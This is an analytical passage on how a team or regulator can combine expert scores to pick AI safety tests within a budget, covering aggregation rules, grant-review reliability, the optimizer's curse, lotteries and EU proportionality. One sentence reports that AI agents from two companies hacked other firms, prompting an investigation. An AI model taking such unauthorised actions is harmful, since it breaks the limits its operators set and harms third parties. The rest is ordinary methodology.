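A team that relies on the best-matched grader for each project benefits from some variety among its graders. The best arrangement puts one grader in the middle of each third of the line, at about 1.7, 5 and 8.3, so no project is more than 1.7 from a grader. The average error variance is then 0.9 if the team uses the best-matched grader's score and 5.2 if it uses the plain mean.

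### The twelve rules

Seven of the rules produce an estimate of each project's value. The other five replace the scores with a vote, a rank or a rescaled number.

| Rule | How it rates a project |
|---|---|
| Mean | averages all the scores |
| Median | takes the middle score |
| Trimmed mean | drops the highest and lowest scores, then averages |
| Winsorized mean | replaces the highest and lowest scores with the nearest remaining ones, then averages |
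| Individual | uses the grader with the most central expertise for every project |
| Delegation | uses the grader whose expertise is closest to the project |
| Inverse-variance weighting | averages the scores, with more weight on more accurate graders |
| Borda count | gives 0 points for a grader's last place, 1 for the next and so on, then adds up the points |
| Yes-or-no vote | counts the graders whose score is above zero |
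| Min-max scaling | stretches each grader's ratings to run from 0 to 1, then adds them |
| z-score | subtracts each grader's average rating, divides by the standard deviation of that grader's ratings, then adds |
| Standard-deviation scaling | does the same without subtracting the average |

With three graders, the trimmed and Winsorized means equal the median. With nine, the trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest scores.

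The Borda count and the three scaling rules start from each grader's score divided by the project's cost, so their totals represent value per dollar. Ge and colleagues multiply each total by the project's cost before filling the knapsack. They also multiply the number of yes votes by the project's cost. This multiplication causes some of the failures described later.

The team can compute the mean from the graders' scores alone, but for delegation and inverse-variance weighting it also has to know how accurate each grader is on each project.

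### Weighting graders by their accuracy

Ge and colleagues call inverse-variance weighting "minimum variance", because it gives the weighted average with the smallest error variance. Let *zⱼ* be the weight on grader *j*, with the weights adding up to 1. If the errors are independent, the variance of the weighted average is

*z*₁²*σ*₁² + *z*₂²*σ*₂² + … + *zₘ*²*σₘ*².

Moving a tiny weight *δ* from grader *k* to grader *j* changes this by about 2*δ*(*zⱼσⱼ*² − *zₖσₖ*²). At the minimum, no such move can reduce the variance, so *zⱼσⱼ*² must be the same for every grader. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/*σⱼ*²:

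*zⱼ* = (1/*σⱼ*²) / (1/*σ*₁² + … + 1/*σₘ*²).

The variance of the result is 1 divided by the sum of the 1/*σⱼ*² terms. This is never more than the variance of the best grader alone.

Suppose three graders score a test at 36, 30 and 51, with error deviations of 2, 4 and 8. The values of 1/*σ*² are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so the weights are 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. The weighted average is

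(16 × 36 + 4 × 30 + 1 × 51) / 21 = 35.6,

compared with a plain mean of 39. The weighted average has an error deviation of about 1.7. The plain mean has one of 3.1, which is worse than using the first grader alone. The least accurate grader gave the highest score, and the plain mean lets that grader count as much as the others.

### Thirty projects under a budget of 15

The main simulation has thirty projects worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 30, and a budget of 15. In one version, each project costs 1, so the best set is the top 15 projects, worth 345 in total. In another version, the cost falls steadily from 1.94 for the least valuable project to 0.06 for the most valuable. The budget then covers the top 21 projects, worth 420 in total, with a little left over.

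For each rule, Ge and colleagues drew 500,000 random sets of project positions, generated the graders' scores and filled the knapsack by dynamic programming. They then averaged the true values of the chosen sets. They repeated this for different numbers of graders and different spreads.

Inverse-variance weighting had the best results with both cost patterns, and delegation was generally a close second. In the worked example, delegation would use the first grader's score of 36, which has an error deviation of 2, only slightly more than the 1.7 for inverse-variance weighting. Delegation falls behind when all the graders have the same background, because it uses one score and discards others that are just as good, while inverse-variance weighting becomes the plain mean.

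Most rules did better with more graders and worse as the spread grew. The best spread for delegation was the same as in the two-project case, because it depends on how well the graders cover the line, not on the number of projects. Rules that estimate value directly mostly beat those that use votes, ranks or rescaled scores, though the gap narrowed with nine graders.

Real graders might narrow it further, because rescaling can correct for graders who are consistently harsh or generous. The simulation has no such graders.

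Ge and colleagues also tried costs that rise in proportion to value. The rules then gave fairly similar results, which the paper doesn't discuss in detail. Every project offers the same value per unit of cost, so any set that uses the whole budget is nearly as good as the best one, which is worth 232. This case may be closer to safety testing than the one with falling costs, since the more expensive tests in the six-test example are mostly worth more. A team whose tests follow this pattern has less to gain from a clever rule than the results with falling costs suggest.

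### Why z-scores and yes-or-no votes did badly

With falling costs, the z-score rule reached only 189 to 191 out of 420. Subtracting a grader's average rating gives every below-average project a negative score, and the knapsack leaves out any project with a negative total, even when there is money for it. A few cheap, valuable projects raise the average value per dollar so much that, when graders make no errors, only the top seven projects are above it. Those seven have a total value of 189 and cost 1.8, which leaves 88% of the budget unspent. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average avoids this problem, and it beat the z-score in every case.

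The same thing would happen in the six-test example, where the average worth per $1,000 is 1.5, exactly the same as C's. A team using z-scores would buy A and B for $15,000, see no benefit in C, and reject D, E and F. It would leave at least $20,000 unspent even if it added C.

With equal costs and three graders, yes-or-no voting reached between 245 and 269 out of 345, depending on the spread. Picking fifteen projects at random would average 232.5. Graders vote yes whenever their score is above zero. Since all the projects have positive values, most get a yes from every grader, so the votes barely distinguish better projects from worse ones.

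Unequal costs make this worse. If every project has the same number of votes, multiplying by cost gives the most expensive projects the highest scores, and any two sets that cost the same get the same total. In the six-test example, if every grader approved every test, the three sets that cost exactly $55,000 would tie, even though they are worth 83, 81 and 65. In the simulation with falling costs and three graders, voting reached only 217 to 275 out of 420.

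Larger errors improved the voting results. When Ge and colleagues quadrupled the error deviations, the results rose to between 267 and 277 with equal costs and between 277 and 310 with falling costs, because random "no" votes broke some of the ties. This suggests that the cutoff was the problem. If graders approved only tests they thought were above average, their votes would separate the projects much better.

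*Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) studies voters who each have a yes-or-no impression of every project and are more likely to approve better ones. If all the projects cost the same, funding the most-approved ones selects the best set with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

When projects differ in cost, even an unlimited number of voters may not be enough to find the best set. Suppose one project would take the whole budget and many others are cheap. If 60% of voters approve the large project and 40% approve each small one, the small ones may be worthless, or good projects whose merits are hard to see. The votes are the same in both cases, so any rule must do badly in one of them. Han and colleagues prove that no voting rule can guarantee more than about half of the best possible value when costs are unrestricted. If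 the most expensive project costs ten times as much as the cheapest, as in the six-test example, the limit is 9/17, or 53%. These limits are for the worst case, and in random simulations with costs that differed by up to a factor of five, the rules did much better than the corresponding limit of 57%.

Han and colleagues also found that voters who all want the best outcome may still have a reason to vote against their own impressions. A vote matters only when it breaks a tie, and a tie among the other voters is itself evidence about the projects. In 1,000 random settings with five equal-cost projects and money for two, only 7 met a necessary condition for honest voting to be stable. A team can partly avoid this problem by asking graders for scores without saying how it will combine them, but it still shouldn't assume that shared goals guarantee honest answers.

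A simple voting rule can also contradict itself. *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives* (Rey and Endriss, 2023) shows this for the method most cities use, which funds projects in order of votes and skips any that no longer fit the budget. In its example, the budget is 4 and three projects cost 2, 2 and 3. One group of voters gives them 10, 1 and 9 votes, and another gives them 1, 10 and 9. Each group's votes select the first two projects. The combined totals are 11, 11 and 18, so the third project is funded first and leaves too little for either of the others. A maximum-likelihood rule picks the set most likely to have produced the votes, so if it picks the same set for two independent groups, it should also pick that set for their combined votes. Rey and Endriss therefore conclude that no assumption about voters' errors could make the cities' method a maximum-likelihood rule. Inverse-variance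 weighting does give a maximum-likelihood estimate of each project's value when the errors are normal.

Another approach is to have voters consider costs themselves. In *knapsack voting*, each voter chooses a set of projects that fits the budget. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues developed this method, described in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2019), and used it in a 2016 youth vote in Boston. Suppose the budget is $300 and a voter may approve only one project. The voter picks the best one, which costs $300, even if two others costing $200 and $100 would be worth more together. With a knapsack ballot, the voter can choose that pair.

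### How ranking can pick a set worth 2 over one worth 11

The Borda count did well when costs were equal, sometimes better than the plain mean. In simulations with the same model of errors and only equal costs, Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024) had already found in *Organizational Selection of Innovation* that adding up ranks often beat averaging scores, especially when the budget covered only a few of many projects. Ranks limit the damage from extreme errors because a grader who enormously overrates one of thirty projects can give it no more than 29 points.

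The same limit hides real differences, which can be disastrous when costs vary. Ge and colleagues give an example with a budget of 1 and graders who make no errors:

| Project | Value | Cost | Value per unit of cost | Borda points | Points × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is projects 1 and 3, which together cost 1 and are worth 11. But the knapsack maximizes the total of the last column, where project 2 has 1 and the other two add up to 0.2, so the team buys project 2, which is worth 2. Project 1 offers fifty times as much value per unit of cost as project 2, but the ranks reduce this to a factor of two, and multiplying by cost then puts the more expensive project 2 ahead. More graders would not help, since they all give the same ranking.

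Ranking the projects by value and using the points directly would avoid this mistake. It would still hide how much better one project is than the next, which a team needs to know to choose between one expensive test and several cheap ones.

The Borda count lost much less value in the thirty-project simulation. With falling costs and three graders, it reached between 404 and 417 out of 420. By Ge and colleagues' own figures, z-scores and yes-or-no votes did far worse, although they describe the Borda count's performance as the worst of all the methods. The Borda count also picks the correct set in the six-test example. Tests A to F get 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and after multiplying by cost, the best affordable total is 150, for B, C and D. Worth per dollar falls fairly evenly in that example, from 2.0 to 1.1, so replacing it with ranks loses little. Ranks can mislead when one test is worth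 far more per dollar than the rest.

Ranking also became more useful as the graders became less reliable. The Borda count beat the plain mean and two of the rescaling rules in the case with quadrupled errors, falling costs and graders from widely varied backgrounds. Inverse-variance weighting and delegation were still the best.

### When the team misjudges who the experts are

The two best rules both require information about how accurate each grader is. Ge and colleagues tested what happens when this information is unreliable, using an error rate *r*. Under delegation, *r* is the probability that the team picks the grader for a project at random. Under inverse-variance weighting, it is the probability that the team uses the plain mean instead.

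Delegation suffered most when the team misjudged the graders' expertise. With three graders and *r* = 0.5, the team still picked the right grader two-thirds of the time, but the value of the chosen set fell significantly, especially with falling costs. A badly matched grader can give a wildly wrong score, and delegation uses no other score to offset it. Inverse-variance weighting held up better, since even at *r* = 1 it was as good as the plain mean. Ge and colleagues therefore recommend it even when the team can't identify expertise accurately. When nothing is known about the graders' accuracy, they suggest the mean or the median, depending on how varied the graders are.

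Their recommendation depends on how they modelled the mistake. A team that knows it can't identify the experts can fall back on the mean, but one that confidently gives the most weight to the wrong grader can do much worse than the mean. In the earlier example with scores of 36, 30 and 51, suppose the team reverses the order of the error deviations and believes the third grader is the most accurate. The weights become 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, and the combined score is 46.3. Its true error deviation is 6.1, twice that of the plain mean. A team without good evidence about its graders' accuracy should keep the weights closer to equal than the formula suggests.

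### When graders disagree about values

All twelve rules treat disagreement between graders as error. But graders may agree on what a test would reveal and still score it differently because they care about different harms. One may be most concerned about biological weapons and another about models that escape human control. In that case, the test has no single true worth to measure errors against, so a grader's "error variance" has no clear meaning. Ge and colleagues include a term for such differences in their general model but leave it out of their simulations.

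Fluschnik, Skowron and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Knapsack*, compare three ways to fill a knapsack for people who want different things:

- The *individually best knapsack* maximizes the sum of everyone's scores for all the chosen items. This gives the same result as using the plain mean.
- The *diverse knapsack* counts only each person's favourite item in the set and maximizes the sum of those scores.
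- The *fair knapsack* adds up each person's scores for the chosen items, adds 1, and maximizes the product of these totals across people.

Suppose a team can afford three tests of equal cost. Two graders give each biology test 10 and each loss-of-control test 0, and a third grader does the reverse. Maximizing the sum selects three biology tests, for a total of 60, even though the third grader gives them all 0. The diverse knapsack selects at least one test of each kind, so that every grader has a favourite worth 10, and the third test can be of either kind. The fair knapsack selects two biology tests and one loss-of-control test, with a product of 21 × 21 × 11 = 4,851, compared with 31 × 31 × 1 = 961 for three biology tests.

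The fair knapsack tends to divide the budget among groups in proportion to their size. In an example by Fluschnik and colleagues, groups of 300, 200 and 100 voters each like a different kind of item, and three other voters each like a kind that nobody else does. The budget covers six items. The individually best knapsack contains six items for the largest group, and the diverse knapsack contains one item of each kind. The fair knapsack contains three items for the largest group, two for the second, one for the third, and none for the three lone voters.

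Adding up scores also favours graders who use higher numbers. If ten graders each like a different set of ten tests, and nine of them give their favourites 10 while one gives 11, a budget for ten tests goes entirely to the last grader's favourites. Min-max scaling would remove this advantage, but it would produce a tie rather than share the budget among the graders.

The diverse and fair rules are harder to compute than the sum. Maximizing the sum is an ordinary knapsack problem, so the dynamic-programming table still works. Under the other two rules, a test's contribution depends on what each grader already gets from the rest of the set, so the table no longer applies. With six tests, the team can still check every set that fits the budget by hand. For longer lists, Fluschnik and colleagues point to a fast approximate method that guarantees about 63% of the best total for the diverse knapsack,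 and about 63% of the logarithm of the best product for the fair one.

Fairness wastes part of the budget if the graders disagree about facts. If the third grader scores biology tests at 0 because they mistakenly believe the model has no biological knowledge, the fair knapsack spends a third of the budget on accommodating that error. A team could check by asking what evidence would change a grader's score. If a fact about the model or the test would change it, the team should treat the disagreement as error and weight the scores by accuracy. Otherwise, the grader is expressing a priority, and the organisation has to decide how much of its budget that priority should get.

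## Grant panels: what happens when real graders decide what to fund

Ge and colleagues generated their graders' errors from a formula, but research funders have scores from real graders. Like a team choosing safety tests, funders use a few experts' scores to choose among costly projects, and several have let researchers analyse those scores. No published study appears to measure how well experts agree about the worth of AI safety tests, so grant and conference reviewing is the closest guide to how noisy such scores would be.

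### How far reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most discouraging result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They re-created the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and a shared pool of 25 applications. The reviewers showed no agreement about which applications were better. They also disagreed about how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

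The usual measure of agreement is *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Suppose true worth has a standard deviation of *τ* across applications, and each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of *σ*. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* scores has a reliability of

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*).

Pier and colleagues' estimate was zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. But the formula also gives a low figure when the applications are about equally good, because *τ* is then small, and NIH had already funded all 25. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found a reliability of 0.61 for the average of three reviewers. When they kept only the best two-thirds of these applications, their estimate fell to zero.

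In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), 412 scientists scored 48 applications, with about 26 reviews of each. Forscher and colleagues estimated that reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. NIH eventually funded all 48 applications, half of them only after revision, so this sample was narrow too. The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), draws on nearly 135,000 reviews at four Norwegian funders.

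| Study | Applications | One reviewer | Average of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25, all funded | 0 | 0 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 (three reviewers) |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 (three reviewers) |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690, full range | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (three to five reviewers) |

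A testing team's shortlist may resemble the narrow samples, since people rarely propose a plainly useless test. If so, graders may be more useful for ruling out weak tests than for ranking good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

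An experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, shows how often decisions differ when reliability is at the upper end of this range. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, had two independent committees review each of 882 papers. The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. They disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers, compared with 35% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, where random decisions would have rejected three quarters. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, also found that about half of acceptances were not repeated in a smaller experiment from 2014.

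The committees disagreed more about the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists. Those choices also depended on how many people a paper would interest, but scores alone showed a similar pattern. A team that can run only a few tests from a long list of good ones should expect chance to play a large part in the selection.

Replacing half the list lowers its quality less than it seems to, because many of the papers that change places are about equally good. Suppose that worths and errors are normally distributed, errors are independent, and all tests cost the same. Selecting by score then achieves a fraction of the gain that perfect selection would have over random selection, and that fraction equals the square root of the reliability. It is 77% when the reliability is 0.6 and still 45% when the reliability is 0.2.

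The NeurIPS experiment also offers the closest evidence on how well people agree about risks from AI. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with three in common. Chance alone would have produced less than one paper in common, so the flags carried some information, but most of them depended on who read the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about what to flag, which suggests that a testing team should define "worth" carefully before it asks for scores.

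Two of Hesselberg and colleagues' findings are relevant to choosing a rule for combining scores. Rescaling each grader's scores to correct for harshness or generosity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed with one another about 15% more than average. Specialists may notice more problems that informed people disagree about, or they may receive the hardest applications. Either way, the finding does not support Ge and colleagues' assumption that graders make smaller errors in their own field.

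### When graders share the same error

Averaging removes independent errors. If any two graders' errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average of *n* scores is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. This is what the team would get from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent graders. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. If each has an error deviation of 8, their average has one of 6.0, compared with 2.7 if they were independent. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a hundred graders are worth less than two independent ones.

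Graders of AI tests could easily share errors, because many of them have read the same papers and seen the same models. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the forecasters and the researchers all greatly overestimated how many participants would succeed.

Discussion can also create shared error. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to about 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. If discussion had brought reviewers closer to the truth, the panels should also have moved closer to each other. A testing team should therefore collect its graders' scores before they talk, and keep those original scores.

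Graders can agree closely and still be wrong, because their errors can be correlated. The correlation between two graders' scores is then (*τ*² + *rσ*²)/(*τ*² + *σ*²). If *τ* is 6, *σ* is 8 and *r* is 0.5, this is 0.68, of which 0.36 comes from true worth and 0.32 from shared error. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of EU research fellowships and training networks, but we can't tell from that agreement whether the reviewers judged well or shared an outlook.

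The same problem affects attempts to measure each grader's accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Solving multiple-criteria R&D project selection problems*, propose weighting reviewers at China's national science foundation by their track records. When a reviewer recommends funding, their weight depends on how often the foundation funded projects they had recommended before. This rewards reviewers for agreeing with past decisions, including mistaken ones.

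Detecting shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, and for grants, researchers have used later publications. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, report that among NIH grants with scores in the top 20%, the scores predicted productivity barely better than chance. An earlier analysis of more than 130,000 funded grants did find a correlation. Publications are also only a rough measure of a project's worth. A testing team could collect its own evidence by recording whether the result of each test it ran changed a decision.

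### Why the winning scores are too high

Even when every score is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated. Suppose ten tests are each truly worth 30 and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 8. The largest of ten standard normal errors averages 1.54, so the top score averages 30 + 1.54 × 8, or about 42. On average, the three highest scores add up to about 116, but a team that buys those three tests gets a total value of only 90.

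Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *t* be the test with the top score and *b* the test that is truly best. Then

*sₜ* − *wₜ* ≥ *sₜ* − *w_b* ≥ *s_b* − *w_b*.

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *t*, and the second because *t* scored at least as high as *b*. The right-hand side averages zero, since nobody picked *b* for its score. The left-hand side, the amount by which the top score exceeds the test's true worth, therefore averages zero or more. The argument also works if *t* and *b* are sets of tests, so it applies to knapsack selection.

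The bias shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. When three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, according to Smith and Winkler, who originally reported 0.22 and corrected it in 2007. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the excess is only 0.07.

Errors that affect all the tests equally also reduce the bias. If a grader overrates every test by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But if all the graders overrate the same test, the bias increases, because averaging doesn't remove the error and the selection favours that test.

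### Shrinking scores towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as one piece of evidence and combine it with what the team would have expected beforehand. If worths vary around a mean of *m* with deviation *τ*, and a score *s* has error deviation *σ*, the best estimate of the test's worth under normal distributions is

*m* + (*s* − *m*) · *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

Suppose *m* is 30 and *τ* is 6. A test with a score of 50 and an error standard deviation of 8 keeps 36/100 of its 20-point lead over the mean, so its estimate is 37.2. A test with a score of 42 and an error standard deviation of 3 keeps 36/45 of its 12-point lead, so its estimate is 39.6. The second test now ranks higher because its score, though lower, is much more reliable.

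The fraction in the formula is the reliability of the score, so the grant studies suggest how much to shrink scores toward the average. With Hesselberg and colleagues' values of 0.50 to 0.65, a test that scores 20 points above average should count as 10 to 13 points above. If graders share errors, scores would need to shrink further.

When all the scores have the same error, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of the tests, but it can change which set the knapsack picks. In the six-test example, the average worth is about 28. Moving every test halfway to 28 raises A from 10 to 19 and lowers D from 35 to 31.5. The best set is then A, B, D, E with a total of 96.5, while B, C, D falls to 83.5. Cheap tests gain the most because a team can buy more of them and each one moves halfway to 28.

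That pull is a mistake if the team already knows that a $5,000 question set is usually worth less than a $25,000 set of agent tasks. The team should shrink each score towards what it expects from a test of that kind and price. Shrinking halfway towards the example's average of 1.5 per $1,000 keeps B, C, D ahead by one point.

Ben-Haim objects that the team must supply *m* and *τ* to use the method. It can estimate them from the scores, by measuring how much the tests' average scores vary and subtracting the part that grader error explains. With a few dozen tests this gives a usable figure, but with six it is little better than a guess. Erosheva and colleagues show that with only two or three reviewers per item, standard methods can estimate *τ* as exactly zero when it is not. Every test would then get the same estimate, and the team would fund as many tests as the budget allowed.

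### Choosing for the worst plausible scores

A cautious team can plan for scores that turn out too high. Ben-Haim describes a form of *robust* selection in which the team subtracts a multiple *h* of each score's error deviation from that score before choosing. The team decides on a total worth it must reach and prefers the set that still reaches it at the largest *h*. For any given *h*, the team can still find the best set with the ordinary knapsack table.

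Suppose the error deviations in the six-test example are 1 for A, 2 for B, 6 for C, 8 for D, 2 for E and 15 for F. The set B, C, D has a total score of 83 and a total deviation of 16. The set A, B, D, E has a total score of 81 and a total deviation of 13. If the team needs at least 60, the first set still reaches it when every score is too high by (83 − 60)/16 = 1.44 times its deviation. The second set can tolerate (81 − 60)/13 = 1.62 times, so it is safer. If the team needs 75, the limits fall to 0.50 for the first set and 0.46 for the second, so the first is safer.

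This approach suits a team that has promised a minimum standard of testing and can't verify its assumptions about the graders. It needs no prior mean, and it shows how much error a plan can tolerate. But it assumes the worst error in every chosen test's score at once. If the errors are independent, the error in the total for B, C and D has a standard deviation of about 10, not 16. A milder version assumes the worst error in only a few of the scores.

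A more serious objection is that robust selection penalises the tests whose worth is hardest to judge. It lowers every score, most of all where graders know least, whereas shrinkage lowers only high scores and raises low ones. Tests for new dangerous capabilities are likely to be among the hardest to judge, so a team that applied robust selection strictly could spend its money on familiar tests and miss the dangers it knows least about.

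### Paying for more grading near the cut-off

More scores would reduce the uncertainty, but getting reliable scores for every test would take many reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that their funders would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers per application for a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good". Extra scores are more useful for tests that a small change in score would move in or out of the chosen set. Graders can help identify these tests. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements where a committee had marked its decision as borderline, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%.

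The extra scores have to be worth their price. Suppose grading a test takes an expert two hours at $150 an hour, and the team wants five more scores each for A, C and E, the tests that separate its two best sets. That costs $4,500. If the money comes out of the $55,000 for testing, the team can no longer afford either set, and the best set it can still afford is worth 76, which is 7 less than before. Even learning the true worths of A, C and E would gain only about 1.7 on average, by letting the team switch between the two sets. The same $4,500 would be well spent if the doubtful item were a human trial costing half a million dollars.

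More graders from the same circle would add little, according to the effective-number formula. Improving the scoring form may cost less than enlarging the panel. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an experiment by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes, who found that reviewers were more consistent when they rated several criteria separately than when they gave one overall score. For safety tests, the criteria might be how severe the harm would be, how likely the result is to surprise the team, and whether anyone would act on the result.

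### Drawing lots among near ties

Some funders accept that they can't tell similar proposals apart, so they choose partly by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists several, including the Health Research Council of New Zealand, whose lottery began in 2013, the Swiss National Science Foundation, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation. Most reject proposals below a threshold and draw at random from the rest. The Swiss foundation estimates a range for each proposal's quality and draws lots only among those whose range includes the funding line. In the paper's reconstruction of the foundation's 2020 round, 28.0% of proposals were funded outright and 3.7% entered a draw with a 54% chance of funding.

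A lottery can't raise the expected worth of the selection if the team trusts its model of the graders' errors. The lottery's expected worth is an average over the selections it could produce, so it can't exceed the expected worth of the best one. Goldberg and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which applies to the Swiss method because it uses such a model.

Goldberg and colleagues argue for drawing lots when no trustworthy model is available. Suppose two tests have overlapping ranges and the team can afford only one. Whichever it picks, the other may be better, so a deliberate choice is certain to be wrong in the worst case, while a coin toss guarantees a one-in-two chance of picking the better test. Their method extends this idea to long lists. In simulations, it did about as well as the Swiss method on average, and in the worst case it captured up to 19 percentage points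 more of the top proposals.

Adding a grant to a lottery can lower some proposals' chances. In the Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 would have cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%, because the lower funding line would have brought more proposals into the draw. Differences in cost are a bigger obstacle for a testing team. Goldberg and colleagues assume that every proposal asks for the same amount, and say it is unclear how to extend their method when costs differ and the funder can't pay for part of a project. A team could avoid this problem by drawing lots between complete sets of tests that each fit the budget. In the six-test example, a coin toss between B, C, D and A, B, D, E has an expected worth of 82, one point below the best set.

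Funders also use lotteries to be fair to applicants and to save reviewers from arguing over ties. Fairness to applicants has no real counterpart in choosing tests, but a developer that can't predict which of two sets the evaluator will run has to prepare for both. Over several rounds, the team would also get results from tests that its graders ranked slightly lower, which would give it some evidence of whether those rankings were meaningful. The team would have to explain to a regulator or the public why it left part of a safety decision to chance, which is easier when the sets' scores are one point apart than when they are ten points apart.

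## Three cyber tests under the EU's proportionality principle

In the earlier examples, a team chose and paid for tests for its own use. A regulator that orders tests spends a company's money, so it has to weigh what each test would reveal against the burden it imposes. Officials at the European Commission and outside researchers have tried this on three tests of hacking ability. They concluded that no single measure shows how informative a test is, but the knapsack method needs one number for each test.

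### The duty to test advanced models

Under the EU AI Act's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

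The Commission's AI Office has begun enforcing the Act. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*) cited a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, but according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

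Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets no minimum budget for testing. It calls for "adequate" computing power, staff and engineering support, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, twice the two-week window in the opening example. The same standard covers outside evaluators, so the testers who told Axios that they now get only days have far less time than the Code considers appropriate. The Code also requires that the people responsible for managing risk have enough money, staff and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses the principle of proportionality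 to interpret this requirement.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Proportionality, a binding principle of EU law, requires any measure a regulator imposes to be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) worked out what this could mean for AI tests after a series of workshops at the AI Office. Several of them work there but wrote in a personal capacity.

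A test is *suitable* if it gives at least a minimum amount of information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues judge this by four criteria:

- It is realistic, so it reflects the conditions an attacker or user would face.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails.
- It is specific to the risk, for example because it measures a skill that an attack needs.
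- It is rigorous, so its results are valid and reliable.

A test is *necessary* if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. It is *balanced* if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides. Whether it does depends on how risky the model seems and how much the provider can afford.

The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and its intrusiveness, which has no obvious price. For example, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights when it runs its own evaluation, and require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do. A knapsack could have a separate limit on intrusiveness, like the one on staff weeks in the six-test example, or exclude tests that are too intrusive.

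Mougan and colleagues represent each evaluation as a point on a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each testing method forms a curve, because an evaluator can run the same method with more tasks or better tools. The necessary evaluations form a *Pareto frontier*, the set of points for which no evaluation with a lower burden is as effective. Balancing then means choosing a point on the frontier.

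Necessity can rule out a test that a knapsack would include. Suppose test X costs 10 and is worth 10, test Y costs 12 and is worth 9, and both address the same risk. Y isn't necessary, because X costs less and is more informative. With a budget of 22, though, a knapsack would include both for a total worth of 19, because it adds up their worths instead of treating them as alternatives. A team could bring the methods closer by allowing at most one test per risk, but it would then lose combinations that are worth more than any single test.

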